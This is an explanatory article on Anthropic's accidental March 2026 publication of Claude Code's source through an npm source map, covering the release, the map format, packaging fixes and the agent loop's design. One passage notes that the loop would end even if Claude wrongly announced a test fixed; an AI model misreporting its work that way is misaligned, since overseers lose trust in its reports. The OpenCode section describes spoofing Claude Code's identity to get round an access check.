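# Anthropic's accidental leak of the Claude Code source code in March 2026

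## Claude Code and its closed source before March 2026

On March 31, 2026, the AI company Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, by leaving a debugging file in a routine update. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the leak exposed more than 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. Days earlier, the company had also exposed a draft announcement of an unreleased model called Mythos.

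### Model, agent and harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file or run a program. If a developer tells a chatbot that a login page crashes whenever the password field is empty, the chatbot can suggest corrected lines, but the developer has to find the right file, paste them in and test them.

Claude Code handles the same request differently. It runs on the developer's computer and sends the complaint to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which runs on the company's servers. It also sends a list of tools that Claude can call to search the project, read a file, edit a file or run a command. Claude calls the search tool, and Claude Code runs the search and sends back the results. Claude then calls tools to read the file with the login code, change two lines of it, and run the project's tests, in that order. Claude Code can pause for the developer's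 permission before making the edit or running the tests. If a test fails, Claude Code sends the error message back to Claude, which tries another change. Once the tests pass, Claude writes a short summary of the fix and the loop ends.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a cycle in which Claude evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is done. The number of rounds depends on the request. A question about existing code may only require reading, whereas a bug fix takes many rounds. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* adds that the user can interrupt at any point to steer Claude.

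Such a system is an agent, though researchers have never agreed on a definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, set practical tests. A product had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls by itself in pursuit of a broad goal, have write access to a computer, and handle vague instructions. The Index excluded tools that could only write code, but it included Claude Code because it can do general work through code.

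The agent harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, selects the text the model sees, checks the model's actions and keeps the loop running. In the login example, the harness did everything except compose Claude's replies. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses the narrower term "coding harness" for a harness built for software work, and gives Claude Code as an example. Anthropic writes in its glossary that ["Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it,"] although in everyday use the name "Claude Code" covers both.

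Because the model and the harness are separate, a leak of Claude Code's source would not expose Claude's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which stay with Anthropic. It would show how Anthropic directs the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, a report for Fortune, noted that at least some of the product's abilities come from the harness, so a competitor could study the code to improve its own harness.

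### Why the program ships as a bundle

At the time of the leak, developers could install Claude Code from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. An npm package is an archive of files that anyone can download with a one-line command and then inspect. As NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* points out, an upload by default includes every file the publisher has not excluded, so a stray file in the wrong folder is published too.

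Anthropic's engineers write Claude Code in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript in which the programmer also declares what kind of data each part of the program handles. These declarations help people and their editing tools catch mistakes, but the finished program doesn't need them, so a build step removes them before a release. A tool called a bundler also merges the source files into one or a few. It usually deletes the comments and shortens names too, so a function name like "checkFilePermission" becomes a letter or two. The resulting bundle is smaller and loads faster.

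The bundle also helps a company keep its code private. A web service can keep its program on its own servers, but a program that runs on the customer's machine has to be delivered to the customer, and a bundle is easy for computers to run but hard for people to read. A patient reader can still work out much of the logic, and any instructions that the program sends to the model usually survive word for word, since the program has to send them. The bundle lacks the original names, the engineers' comments and the arrangement of the files. A source map, the kind of debugging file that Anthropic published in March 2026, can restore all of these.

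### Release and commercial standing

Anthropic released Claude Code on February 24, 2025, together with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developer Willison called it a preview of a command-line tool, which users operate by typing in a terminal window, and The Decoder described access as limited. Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025.

Claude Code remained a niche product for much of that year. VentureBeat dates its breakthrough to December 2025 and the first days of January 2026, and credits users more than Anthropic's updates. A plugin named after the *Simpsons* character Ralph Wiggum had popularised a brute-force method of feeding every failure back to Claude in a loop until the code passes its tests.

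When Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, it put Claude Code's run-rate revenue (current revenue projected over a full year) at more than $2.5 billion, over a sixth of the company's $14 billion total. Claude Code had been on general sale for nine months. Its run-rate revenue and weekly users had both more than doubled since the start of the year, and business customers supplied over half of the revenue. Anthropic also cited an outside estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits (recorded code changes) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. These figures come from a fundraising announcement, but even if they are considerably overstated, Claude Code was one of Anthropic's main businesses.

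### A public repository without the program

Despite its name, Anthropic's public GitHub repository anthropics/claude-code did not contain the program's source code by 2026. Developers could report bugs there and copy add-ons. In the days after the leak, a takedown removed a fork, or linked copy, of this repository that belonged to a developer known as Theo. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that his fork held no leaked code, only a proposed edit to a "skill", a set of instructions that Claude can load for a particular kind of task.

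Outsiders had to infer how Claude Code worked. Seven weeks before the leak, Malik (2026) pieced together an account from Anthropic's documentation and its software development kit, which lets other programmers build on the same agent loop. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by VentureBeat in January 2026, forbade customers to reverse engineer its services or use them to build a competing product.

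OpenAI and Google had published the code of Claude Code's two closest rivals, the terminal coding agents Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. OpenAI distributes Codex under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to reuse the code. Closed code was still the norm across the wider market. The Index by Staufer and colleagues lists 23 of its 30 products as fully closed and seven, including Codex and Gemini CLI, as having an open framework or harness. On the day of the leak, the developer who blogs as alex000kim argued that OpenAI and Google had released only a toolkit, not the full inner workings of a flagship product, but the Index's classification gives that argument little support.

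Anthropic published a fair amount about Claude Code even though its source code was closed. Of the 30 systems in the Index, it was the only one for which Staufer and colleagues found public information in all eight of their safety categories.

### The exposure of February 2025

Claude Code's source had leaked once before. In February 2025, Nolan writes, an early version exposed its original source code, including how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems, and Anthropic withdrew the software and took the public code down. CodePawl, in *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map*, adds that the same kind of file caused both this leak and the one in 2026. By this account, Anthropic pulled the package from npm and had the registry's stored copies cleared, but someone recovered the source from an editor's undo history.

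Sources disagree on how often this happened. Axios called the 2026 leak the second in just over a year, while CodePawl counted at least three. InfoQ (2026) mentions earlier "versions", in the plural, that reportedly shipped with full source maps in 2025, and Noqta, a less established site, identifies them as 0.2.8 and 0.2.28. The February exposure is well documented, but there is less evidence for the version numbers and the third leak.

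Copies spread on GitHub, and Anthropic responded with takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that lets a copyright owner ask a host to remove infringing material. GitHub (2025) published one dated March 10, 2025, two weeks after Claude Code's first release, that targeted the repository dnakov/claude-code. Anthropic named fewer than 200 forks, but it also declared that, based on a representative number it had reviewed, all or most of the forks infringed as much as the original. Because the network of linked copies held more than a hundred repositories, GitHub acted on that declaration and applied the notice to all 438.

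GitHub (2025) applied a second notice, about a project called OpenAGI, to 15 repositories. In it, Anthropic quoted the project's own description, according to which the developer had built OpenAGI from TypeScript "extracted from the official Claude Code package" and had removed the login requirement. An ordinary bundle contains only JavaScript, so this description fits code recovered from a source map much better than code worked out by reading the bundle. The dnakov notice contains no comparable statement about where the code came from.

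In both notices, Anthropic stated that the work was not under an open-source licence. It also named the public anthropics/claude-code repository as the home of the original work, although the program's source was not there. Anthropic partly explained this in the OpenAGI notice, writing that the repository, when first created, "contained additional files beyond what is now shown", but it did not say which files.

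### The dispute with OpenCode

In the months before the leak, Anthropic was also fighting over who could use Claude through third-party software. Developers can pay for each unit of text through the API, the interface through which programs call the model. They can also buy a subscription for a flat monthly fee, up to $200 for the Max plan at the time, and use Claude in Anthropic's own applications, including Claude Code.

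OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that works with models from several companies, let users access Claude through a flat-fee subscription without using Anthropic's application. Signing in to a Claude subscription produces a token, a credential that a program sends with each request. OpenCode sent that token along with identifying text that made its requests look like Claude Code's. On January 9, 2026, Anthropic's servers began rejecting such requests with a message that the credential was valid only for Claude Code. The company gave no advance notice, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a critical history by a developer who used both tools.

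Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, said that Anthropic had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". He argued that other harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic could not diagnose, and that users then blamed the model. He admitted that the new filters had banned some accounts by mistake.

Many developers suspected that the reason was cost. One of them, quoted by VentureBeat, estimated that a month of heavy use could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices. But he was talking about Claude Code itself, so cost alone does not explain why Anthropic blocked only third-party programs. Control is a better explanation, because Anthropic can set how fast an agent consumes text and collect data on how people use it only in its own program. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer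 hostile". Others thought Anthropic had been lenient, since it could have closed the accounts or billed them at API rates.

In February, Anthropic added the restriction to its consumer terms, about six weeks after it began enforcing it. On March 19, 2026, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, merged a change titled "anthropic legal requests". A summary by the user _squared_, in *GitHub Pull Request*, lists what he removed: the plugin for signing in with a Claude account, a prompt file written for Claude, and Anthropic's place among the suggested providers. The change drew 540 thumbs-down and 18 thumbs-up on GitHub. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to let its own subscribers use their plans inside OpenCode.

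Twelve days later, the source code of Claude Code, which OpenCode had been imitating, was public. Anthropic did not soften its position. From early April, subscribers who wanted to use Claude in outside tools had to buy extra usage or switch to an API key, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*. In May, the company announced a monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on the plan, for automated use outside Claude Code, which would be charged at API prices. As of November 2026, Anthropic still barred outside developers from routing their users' requests through subscription accounts, but let those users sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code.

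## How a debugging file exposed the source on March 31, 2026

Bundles are hard to read, even for the engineers who wrote the code. If a bundled program crashes on a customer's machine, the error report may place the fault at line 1, column 48,210, in a function called "q7", and an engineer can learn almost nothing from that. A source map links each position in the bundle to the file, line and name that the engineer originally wrote. Ecma International's *Source map format specification* (2024), the first edition of a formal standard for these files, says they are used to debug a program while looking at its original source and to translate error reports on a server. For a program like Claude Code, a company can do both with a copy of the map kept on its own machines.

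### What a source map contains

A source map is a text file in JSON, a common format for labelled data. In the current draft standard, Ecma International's *Source map format specification* (2026), the `sources` field lists the names or addresses of the original files, and the optional `sourcesContent` field holds their complete text in the same order. The `names` field lists the original names of functions and variables. The `mappings` field is a string of coded positions that links the bundle to the original files and names.

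Suppose a developer writes a file called `delivery.ts` with three lines of TypeScript:

```
// Staff pay no delivery charge.
const deliveryCharge = (isStaff: boolean) => isStaff ? 0 : 5;
console.log(deliveryCharge(true));
```

A bundler removes the comment and the type declaration (`: boolean`), shortens the names, and replaces `true` with the shorter equivalent `!0`:

```
const d=e=>e?0:5;console.log(d(!0));
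```

It can also write a map to go with this line:

```
{
  "version": 3,
  "file": "out.js",
  "sources": ["delivery.ts"],
  "sourcesContent": ["// Staff pay no delivery charge.\nconst deliveryCharge = (isStaff: boolean) => isStaff ? 0 : 5;\nconsole.log(deliveryCharge(true));"],
  "names": ["deliveryCharge", "isStaff"],
  "mappings": "MACMA,EAAkBC"
}
```

Commas divide the `mappings` string into segments, and each segment encodes up to five numbers. `MACMA` stands for 6, 0, 1, 6, 0. Counting from zero, this means the text at column 6 of the bundle (the `d`) comes from file 0, line 1, column 6. Its original name is entry 0 in `names`, "deliveryCharge". To save space, the next segment records only the changes from the one before. `EAAkBC` stands for 2, 0, 0, 18, 1, so the text two columns later (the `e`) comes from the same file and line, 18 columns to the right, and its original name is the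 next in the list, "isStaff". A real map would have many more segments, because it covers the whole bundle.

A debugger needs these positions, but recovering the source doesn't require them. A person creates a file with the name given in `sources`, copies in the matching text from `sourcesContent`, and turns each `\n` back into a line break. The result is `delivery.ts` exactly as the developer wrote it, including the comment and the type. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists a repository with a short script that restores Claude Code this way, going through the two lists and writing each text to its own file.

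The same map would reveal much less without `sourcesContent`. A reader could change `d` back to `deliveryCharge`, but could not recover the comment or the type. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper that proposes security checks for AI-generated code, therefore treats a map with only positions as a minor leak and a map with `sourcesContent` as complete disclosure.

The `sourcesContent` field holds the full text of each file, so it can preserve code that the bundle lacks. Bundlers delete code that can never run, such as a feature behind a switch that the developer has turned off for public releases. According to AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), Anthropic had removed unreleased features from the public version of Claude Code this way. People who read the map could still find those features.

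### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm at 22:36 UTC on March 30, 2026, according to *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026), an analysis based on the registry's own records. VentureBeat (2026) reported that the package contained a 59.8 MB source map. The map was probably more than four times the size of the program it described, since the main program file in version 2.1.92, released four days later, was about 13.2 MB.

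Many reports put the release on March 31 instead. VentureBeat wrote that Anthropic had released the version that morning, as did Ars Technica in a passage reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Entire Claude Code CLI Source Code* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* gives March 30, and the registry's record supports that date. The confusion probably arose because the leak was discovered on March 31 and Anthropic's statement that day began with "Earlier today".

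Nobody publicly pointed out the map for almost ten hours. By 4:23 am Eastern time on March 31, Chaofan Shou, a security researcher and an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, had announced the find on X and linked to an archive of the source files. His post drew millions of views, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*. Within hours people had copied the code to several GitHub repositories, and they forked one of them tens of thousands of times before Anthropic's takedown notices took effect.

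The usual figures for the size of the leak, about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines, come from the description of a GitHub copy, according to heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026). Anthropic confirmed only that the release had "included some internal source code".

Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88 on March 31, though the exact time is unclear. heise online reported that the company had already replaced it with a clean version, but knew of no official statement at the time. The next new version, 2.1.89, did not reach npm until 7:32 pm Eastern, some 25 hours after the faulty release and more than five hours after the time stamp on Nolan's report, which quotes Anthropic's statement. The clean version was therefore probably an older one, which npm would offer once the newest was removed. On April 5, *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* found that npm still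 listed 2.1.88 in the package's history but that the download link no longer worked, though by then the withdrawal could do little about the copies already made.

In a statement to VentureBeat, Fortune, Axios and other outlets, Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and promised measures to prevent another. AkitaOnRails called this technically true but objected that the result was the same. The distinction still matters to customers, because an intruder in Anthropic's systems could have reached much more than one program's source code.

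### Whether the map contained the code

News reports disagreed about what was in the map. Axios reported that it pointed to a ZIP archive of the source code on Anthropic's own cloud storage. InfoQ gave the same account and identified the storage service as Cloudflare's R2. If that account is right, Anthropic made two mistakes. It published the map, and it left the archive open to anyone with the address.

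People who unpacked the map found the source inside it. The map in the repository listed by Ecosyste.ms has 4,756 entries under `sources`, each with its text in `sourcesContent`. The repository's maintainer reports that this map is identical to the one in the npm package. SourcePulse's *claude-code-sourcemap* describes another repository whose author extracted about 4,756 files by the same method. Of these, 1,884 were TypeScript files, which matches the figure of "about 1,900". The rest were probably mostly outside libraries, because a bundler combines them with a company's own code. Nobody can now download the original package from npm to repeat the check, but the two repositories agree on the count, and neither extraction required a ZIP archive.

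Shou did, however, link to an archive. Penligent, a security company, notes that public posts gave the archive's address as "src.zip" on r2.dev. Cloudflare provides that domain to any customer who makes R2 storage public, so the address does not show that the archive was Anthropic's. Most likely someone unpacked the map, compressed the files and uploaded them, and reporters then mistook the link in Shou's post for a link inside the map. The reports of an Anthropic archive do not quote the line of the map that supposedly pointed to it, and Anthropic's statement did not mention an archive. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* was more careful than most and stated only that a Cloudflare storage bucket "is believed" to have held the files.

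### How the map got into the package

A publisher can keep files out of an npm package by listing what to leave out in a file called `.npmignore`, or by listing what to include in the `files` field of the package's settings. The line `*.map` in `.npmignore` would normally have excluded every source map. AkitaOnRails concluded that somebody at Anthropic had forgotten this line or had failed to turn off source maps in the build. *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source* states as fact that the line was forgotten, but doesn't cite Anthropic's configuration.

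This explanation must be right in one sense, since no working rule kept the map out, but it does not explain why the map appeared in this release. VentureBeat advised anyone who had to stay on npm to go back to version 2.1.86, which it called verified and safe. If that is correct, something changed between 2.1.86 and 2.1.88, either in the settings or in how someone carried out the release.

Others blamed Bun, the JavaScript toolkit that Anthropic had acquired and used to build Claude Code. InfoQ and AkitaOnRails write that Bun generates source maps unless the developer turns them off, but NodeSource cites Bun's documentation, which it says calls for none in production builds. Even if Bun does generate maps by default, that would explain only why a map existed on the build machine, not how it got into the package. The default would also have applied to the earlier releases.

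NodeSource proposed a more specific cause, a Bun bug open since early 2026 that made Bun generate and serve source maps even when the developer had asked for production mode. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, replied that the bug "has nothing to do with claude code". AkitaOnRails quotes him as saying that it affects Bun's development server for web pages, whereas Claude Code runs in a terminal and its build does not use that server. Sumner had an interest in clearing Bun, but other developers can check his account of how the bug works in Bun's public code.

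Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, also ruled out Bun and called the leak "just a developer error". In a longer post he blamed a manual release step that the team should have automated better. He added that the process, the culture or the infrastructure is to blame for such a mistake, never one person. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* connects this attitude with the blameless post-mortem, a practice that Google popularised. Engineers study a failure without looking for a culprit, so that people report mistakes honestly.

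Cherny's account is the best available, partly because he was in a position to know and partly because a manual step can go wrong in one release after going right in many others. It also fits with a missing exclusion rule, since a person may have been doing by hand what the rule should have done. The published accounts do not identify the manual step. As of April 5, *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* had found no public incident report from Anthropic and no mention of the leak in the change notes for the next four versions.

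Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX who reviewed the leak for Fortune, told Nolan that it looked as if someone had taken a shortcut that bypassed the normal release safeguards. Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed them. Paz was judging from outside, and Cherny's description of a manual step within the release process fits Anthropic's denial better. But the denial is not very reassuring, because if the safeguards worked as intended, they did not include an effective check for a 59.8 MB file that did not belong in the package.

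Paz also said that large companies usually have several checks before a release, "like a vault requiring several keys to open", and that Anthropic seemed to lack such a process. This criticism applies even if he was wrong about the shortcut.

### What the leak did not expose

Claude's weights and Anthropic's customer records are on the company's servers, so a source map for a program that runs on customers' own computers would not contain them. The public has to rely more on Anthropic's word that no credentials were exposed, because developers sometimes leave passwords or keys in source code.

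*Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* found no public evidence for claims on social media that Anthropic had leaked all of its internal code. It says that a package for one program would not contain things like model training code, the systems that run the models, private servers or unrelated internal projects. The map also lacked the history of changes to the code, and there would have been no reason to include automated tests in it. `sourcesContent` does preserve comments, although the same analysis suggests they might be missing. AkitaOnRails quotes one in which an Anthropic engineer recorded how many requests a fault was wasting each day.

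Without the leak, a patient reader could study the features that customers were already using by reading the bundle, but could not see the code that the bundler had deleted. A commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that the leak had changed little, since "anyone who really wanted that already had it," which is a fair point only about the features already in use.

Paz was more concerned about what the code might reveal about Anthropic's other systems. He told Nolan that sophisticated attackers might use any details it exposed of internal APIs and processes to learn how Anthropic deploys its models and to look for ways around the safeguards.

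### Checks that would have caught the map

The simplest precaution is to check the package's contents before publishing it. As InfoQ points out, the command `npm pack --dry-run` lists the files npm would include, without uploading anything. The 59.8 MB map would have been hard to miss. But somebody has to remember to run the command and read the list, so this precaution has the same weakness as the manual step Cherny described.

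An automated check does not depend on anyone's memory. DevOps Daily's *Claude Code Source Leaked via npm Source Maps* gives a script that builds the package, lists its contents and stops the release if it finds a file ending in ".map". *VibeGuard* also opens each map to check whether `sourcesContent` contains text. It raises its most serious warning when a package has neither a `.npmignore` file nor a list of files to include.

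Many teams scan code when a programmer commits it, which means recording a change in the project's history. *VibeGuard* explains that such a scan would have found nothing wrong here, because the build process created the map, a legitimate debugging file, after programmers had committed the code. Only a check on the finished package could have found the problem.

DevOps Daily also recommends npm's provenance feature, which links each published version to the automated run that built it. This would not have prevented the map from being published, because an automated run can also package the wrong files. It does show users whether a release came from the usual automated system or from somebody's laptop.

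A company could also stop generating source maps, but then its engineers would struggle to read crash reports. Penligent notes that Sentry, a service that collects these reports, recommends that developers upload their maps directly to it, so they can still use the maps without making them public.

### How Anthropic changed its packaging

Cherny said soon after the leak that his team had made "a few improvements to the automation" and that a couple more were coming. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* examined version 2.1.92 on April 5 and found a single bundled program file, a few supporting files and no source map. The bundle also lacked the line that normally points a debugger to a source map.

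A larger change followed on April 17 with version 2.1.113, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). Until then, the npm package had delivered a JavaScript bundle that ran on Node, a separate program for running JavaScript. From that version on, npm installed a native binary, a ready-to-run program built for the user's operating system and processor. The installation command stayed the same.

Anthropic (2026) did not mention the leak in its release notes for that week. It wrote that its standalone installer already supplied this binary and that "npm now matches it". The company had also begun steering users away from npm before the change. VentureBeat's report on the leak already described the standalone installer as Anthropic's recommended method, and by April 5 the project's README, its public introductory page, listed npm installation as deprecated. The leak may have sped up the move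 to binaries, but the available evidence does not show that the leak caused it.

The new format is harder to inspect than a JavaScript file, but a determined person can presumably still extract the JavaScript from it. In July, Willison (2026) searched the binary on his Mac for readable text and found the version number of an unreleased copy of Bun. Claude Code therefore still ran on a JavaScript engine, which was now packed into the same file as the program.

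Anthropic kept npm as an option, so it still needed to check each package for stray files. By November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the standalone installer was the official default, and its installations updated automatically in the background.

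## How the leaked program runs a task and manages its context

Because the leak exposed the original names and comments, outsiders could study Claude Code as they would any open-source program. On April 14, 2026, two weeks after the leak, four researchers published a detailed account, *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They studied version 2.1.88, which they got from a public extraction of the npm package. In each part of the program, they looked for points where other coding agents work differently, then traced Claude Code's choice to particular files and functions.

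They also graded their evidence, ranking claims that cite a file or function highest. Anthropic's documentation ranks next, since it shows what the company intended but perhaps not what it built. Inferences from patterns in the code and other readers' analyses rank lowest. The researchers acknowledge that source code cannot show why engineers made a choice, which feature flags Anthropic had turned on for customers, or how often a piece of code runs.

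*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, July 2026) compared the same leaked source with the code of ten other harnesses. Where the two teams agree, they have probably read the code correctly, but both described how the program is built without measuring it in use.

### One request from start to finish

Liu and colleagues follow the request "Fix the failing test in auth.test.ts" through the program. The file holds automated tests for a project's login code. A turn covers everything from the request to Claude's final answer and usually takes several calls to the model.

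Claude retains nothing between calls, so Claude Code has to assemble the context for each one. It starts with the system prompt, Anthropic's standing instructions to the model, then adds the state of the project's version history, the user's own instruction files, descriptions of the tools, and the conversation so far, which at this point is one sentence. The source defines up to 54 built-in tools, but only 19 are always present. To save space, Claude Code can list some tools by name only, and Claude looks up the full descriptions when needed.

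Claude answers the first call by asking to run `npm test`, which should reproduce the failure. Claude Code checks the request against its permission rules, runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, and the cycle repeats as in the earlier login example. On the second call, Claude might ask to read the test file and two source files together, on the third to edit one line, and on the fourth to run the tests again. On the fifth call it makes no tool request, and the loop ends.

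The main stop condition is a reply from Claude that contains no tool request. The loop can also end because it reaches a set number of rounds, the conversation no longer fits in the context window, the developer interrupts, or a hook (a script the user has attached to an event) stops it. The main condition depends on Claude's judgement, so the loop would normally end even if Claude wrongly announced that the test was fixed. Barbaste and colleagues also found no automatic check for a model that keeps repeating itself. Google's Gemini CLI, by comparison, aborts after five identical tool calls.

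Claude Code can recover from some problems without ending the turn. When a reply hits its length limit, the program can ask again with a higher limit, up to three times per turn. If the chosen model fails, the program can switch to another.

The terminal program, the editor extensions and the software development kit all use this loop. Claude Code follows one sequence of steps without backtracking, while other agent designs lay out the permitted steps as a graph or explore several possible sequences before choosing one. Liu and colleagues describe Claude Code's approach as giving up some thoroughness for simplicity and speed. Claude can still recover from a bad edit, but only by noticing the problem and making another edit.

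### Why reads run together and changes run singly

A single reply from Claude can contain several tool requests. In the example, Claude asked for three files at once. The order does not matter, so Claude Code reads them in parallel to save time.

Claude Code runs tools one at a time if they can change something. If Claude requested an edit and a test run in the same reply and both started together, the tests might run on the old code and report a failure that the edit fixes. Two simultaneous edits to one file could overwrite each other.

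Barbaste and colleagues found that the program treats every tool as unsafe to run in parallel unless its programmer has marked it as safe. If the programmer forgets to mark a safe tool, Claude Code runs slower but does not corrupt files. Even edits to unrelated files must run one at a time. OpenHands, an open-source agent, instead lets each tool declare which files or terminal it needs and delays only the calls that conflict.

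Claude Code starts running the first tool requested in a reply while later requests are still arriving. It returns the results in the order of the requests, even if a later one finishes first, because the model takes them in that order. If a shell command fails, Claude Code cancels the other commands still running alongside it.

### Five steps that shorten the context

Every file Claude reads and every test log stays in the conversation, which Claude Code sends again with each call, so a long session would eventually overflow the context window. According to VILA-Lab's *Dive into Claude Code*, the web page accompanying the study by Liu and colleagues, the window was about 200,000 tokens for older models and a million for the Claude 4.6 series.

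The source contains five steps for shortening the context before a model call. They run in a fixed order, from least to most disruptive.

1. Budget reduction replaces any oversized tool result with a short reference to it. AkitaOnRails gives the limit as 50,000 characters, or very roughly 12,500 tokens.
2. Snip removes older stretches of the conversation.
3. Microcompact makes finer cuts among the tool results. It selects them by their identification numbers and never looks at their content.
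4. Context collapse replaces part of the conversation with a summary, but only in the copy that Claude sees. The full version remains in the program's history.
5. Auto-compact asks the model to summarise the conversation and continues from the summary. It runs only if the context is still too long after the other four steps.

Claude Code estimates the conversation's length from a token count attached to Claude's latest reply, and that count predates any cuts snip has just made. Snip therefore separately passes auto-compact the amount it removed. Otherwise, auto-compact might summarise a conversation that was already short enough.

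Customers may not have had all five layers of the pipeline that many summaries describe. All five are in the source, but the source doesn't show how much of the pipeline was running. Snip, context collapse and part of microcompact depend on feature flags, and AkitaOnRails lists history snipping among the features that Anthropic had not yet released. An ordinary copy of version 2.1.88 may have had only budget reduction, a simpler microcompact and auto-compact.

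An example session shows how the five steps would work together if all were on. Barbaste and colleagues report that auto-compact starts 13,000 tokens below the model's "effective" window, which would be at 187,000 tokens if that window were the full 200,000. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a later study of harness costs, measured compaction at a median of 168,000 tokens when Claude Code ran another company's model with the default window. The example uses 168,000 because the program probably also sets aside room for the model's reply.

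Suppose a developer has been working for several hours and the context has reached 166,000 tokens. About 20,000 of these are the system prompt, tool descriptions and instruction files. Claude then reads four files of 4,500 tokens each and runs a test that prints a 30,000-token log. This would bring the context to 214,000 tokens, which is too long to send.

| Step | Effect in this example | Tokens left |
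|---|---|---|
| Budget reduction | A 1,000-token reference replaces the log | 185,000 |
| Snip | The oldest exchanges disappear | 180,000 |
| Microcompact | Several old tool results disappear | 174,000 |
| Context collapse | A short summary stands in for a finished subtask | 170,000 |
| Auto-compact | A 5,000-token summary replaces the conversation, and the four files return | 43,000 |

If the session had been 5,000 tokens shorter to begin with, the first four steps would have brought it down to 165,000, and auto-compact would not have run. Claude would have kept most of the conversation in its original words.

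The four files return because Claude Code restores some of what Claude was using. Barbaste and colleagues put the limit at five files and 50,000 tokens. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, which describes a later version, adds that the most recently modified files come first and that a file over 5,000 tokens returns only as a path. Claude Code also reloads the system prompt, the project's main instruction file and its saved memory from disk.

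Everything else survives only if the summary includes it. If the developer said three hours ago not to touch the payments code and the summary omits that instruction, Claude no longer knows about it. The handbook therefore recommends using the project's main instruction file for any rule that must survive. The original messages remain in the transcript on the user's disk, because compaction adds a summary without changing the earlier lines, but Claude no longer sees them.

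Liu and colleagues note that users will struggle to predict how the steps interact. Auto-compact leaves a summary that users can see, but context collapse shows them nothing. If the program dropped its oldest messages instead, users would know what it had lost, though it would lose more information.

Barbaste and colleagues found that seven of the eleven harnesses summarise near the model's context limit. Gemini CLI starts earlier, at half the limit, and keeps the latest 30% of the history word for word.

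### A compaction failure that kept repeating

Auto-compact can fail because it depends on a call to a model. A failed attempt doesn't shorten the conversation, so compaction is still needed before the next call. Until Anthropic added a limit, the program could keep retrying.

In a comment quoted by AkitaOnRails, an engineer recorded that compaction had failed at least 50 times in a row in 1,279 sessions, and 3,272 times in one of them. The engineer put the waste at about 250,000 calls a day across all users.

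The fix, three lines of code, makes Claude Code stop trying to compact after three consecutive failures. The session can continue, but it may then run out of context space and end with an error, which is still better than making thousands of useless calls. Elsewhere in the loop, a similar guard limits an emergency form of compaction to once per turn. This form, also behind a feature flag, can run when the context is almost full.

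### How the price of repetition shaped the design

A turn with twenty model calls sends much the same text twenty times. Prompt caching makes this affordable. Anthropic's servers keep the processed form of a request, for five minutes by default, and reuse it if the next request begins with exactly the same text. According to VILA-Lab, reading text from the cache costs 10% of the normal input price, and writing text to it costs 125%.

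If we ignore the context's growth during the turn, twenty calls with a 100,000-token context would cost as much as 2 million ordinary input tokens without caching. With caching, the first call costs the equivalent of 125,000 tokens and each of the other nineteen costs 10,000, for a total of 315,000, about a sixth as much. A call that misses the cache and has to write the whole context again costs 12.5 times as much as one that hits it.

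The match must begin at the first word, so a change near the start of the context makes the cache unusable for everything after it. Claude Code therefore puts stable text first. Barbaste and colleagues describe a marked boundary in the system prompt. The sections before it are the same for everyone, so the servers can reuse them across sessions. The sections that vary come after it. Some subagents start with an exact copy of the parent's prompt, so they can use its cache too. Claude Code also reads the project's version history and instruction files once per session instead of before every call, which keeps that part of the context stable.

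Caching also makes it expensive to shorten a conversation. Suppose microcompact removes an old 2,000-token result from the beginning of a 150,000-token context. Each later call then costs the equivalent of 200 tokens less, but the servers have to process the remaining 148,000 tokens again, at an extra cost equivalent to about 170,000 tokens. It would take more than 800 further calls for the savings to cover that cost.

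Microcompact deals with this in two ways. The first takes the cache into account. Liu and colleagues found that it prepares "cache edits" and waits for the server to report how many tokens it deleted. Apparently the server can remove text from its stored copy without processing the rest again. The second depends on elapsed time, probably because once the cache has expired, the server has to process the remaining text again anyway.

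Auto-compact sends the whole conversation to the model to get a summary, so reusing the existing cache matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues quote a source comment describing a January 2026 experiment. When the summary request did not share the main conversation's cache, it missed the cache 98% of the time, and these misses accounted for about 0.76% of all cache writing across Anthropic's "fleet", presumably all Claude Code sessions. That is a large share for an operation that most sessions need rarely, if at all. A feature flag in the leaked version controls whether the request shares the cache.

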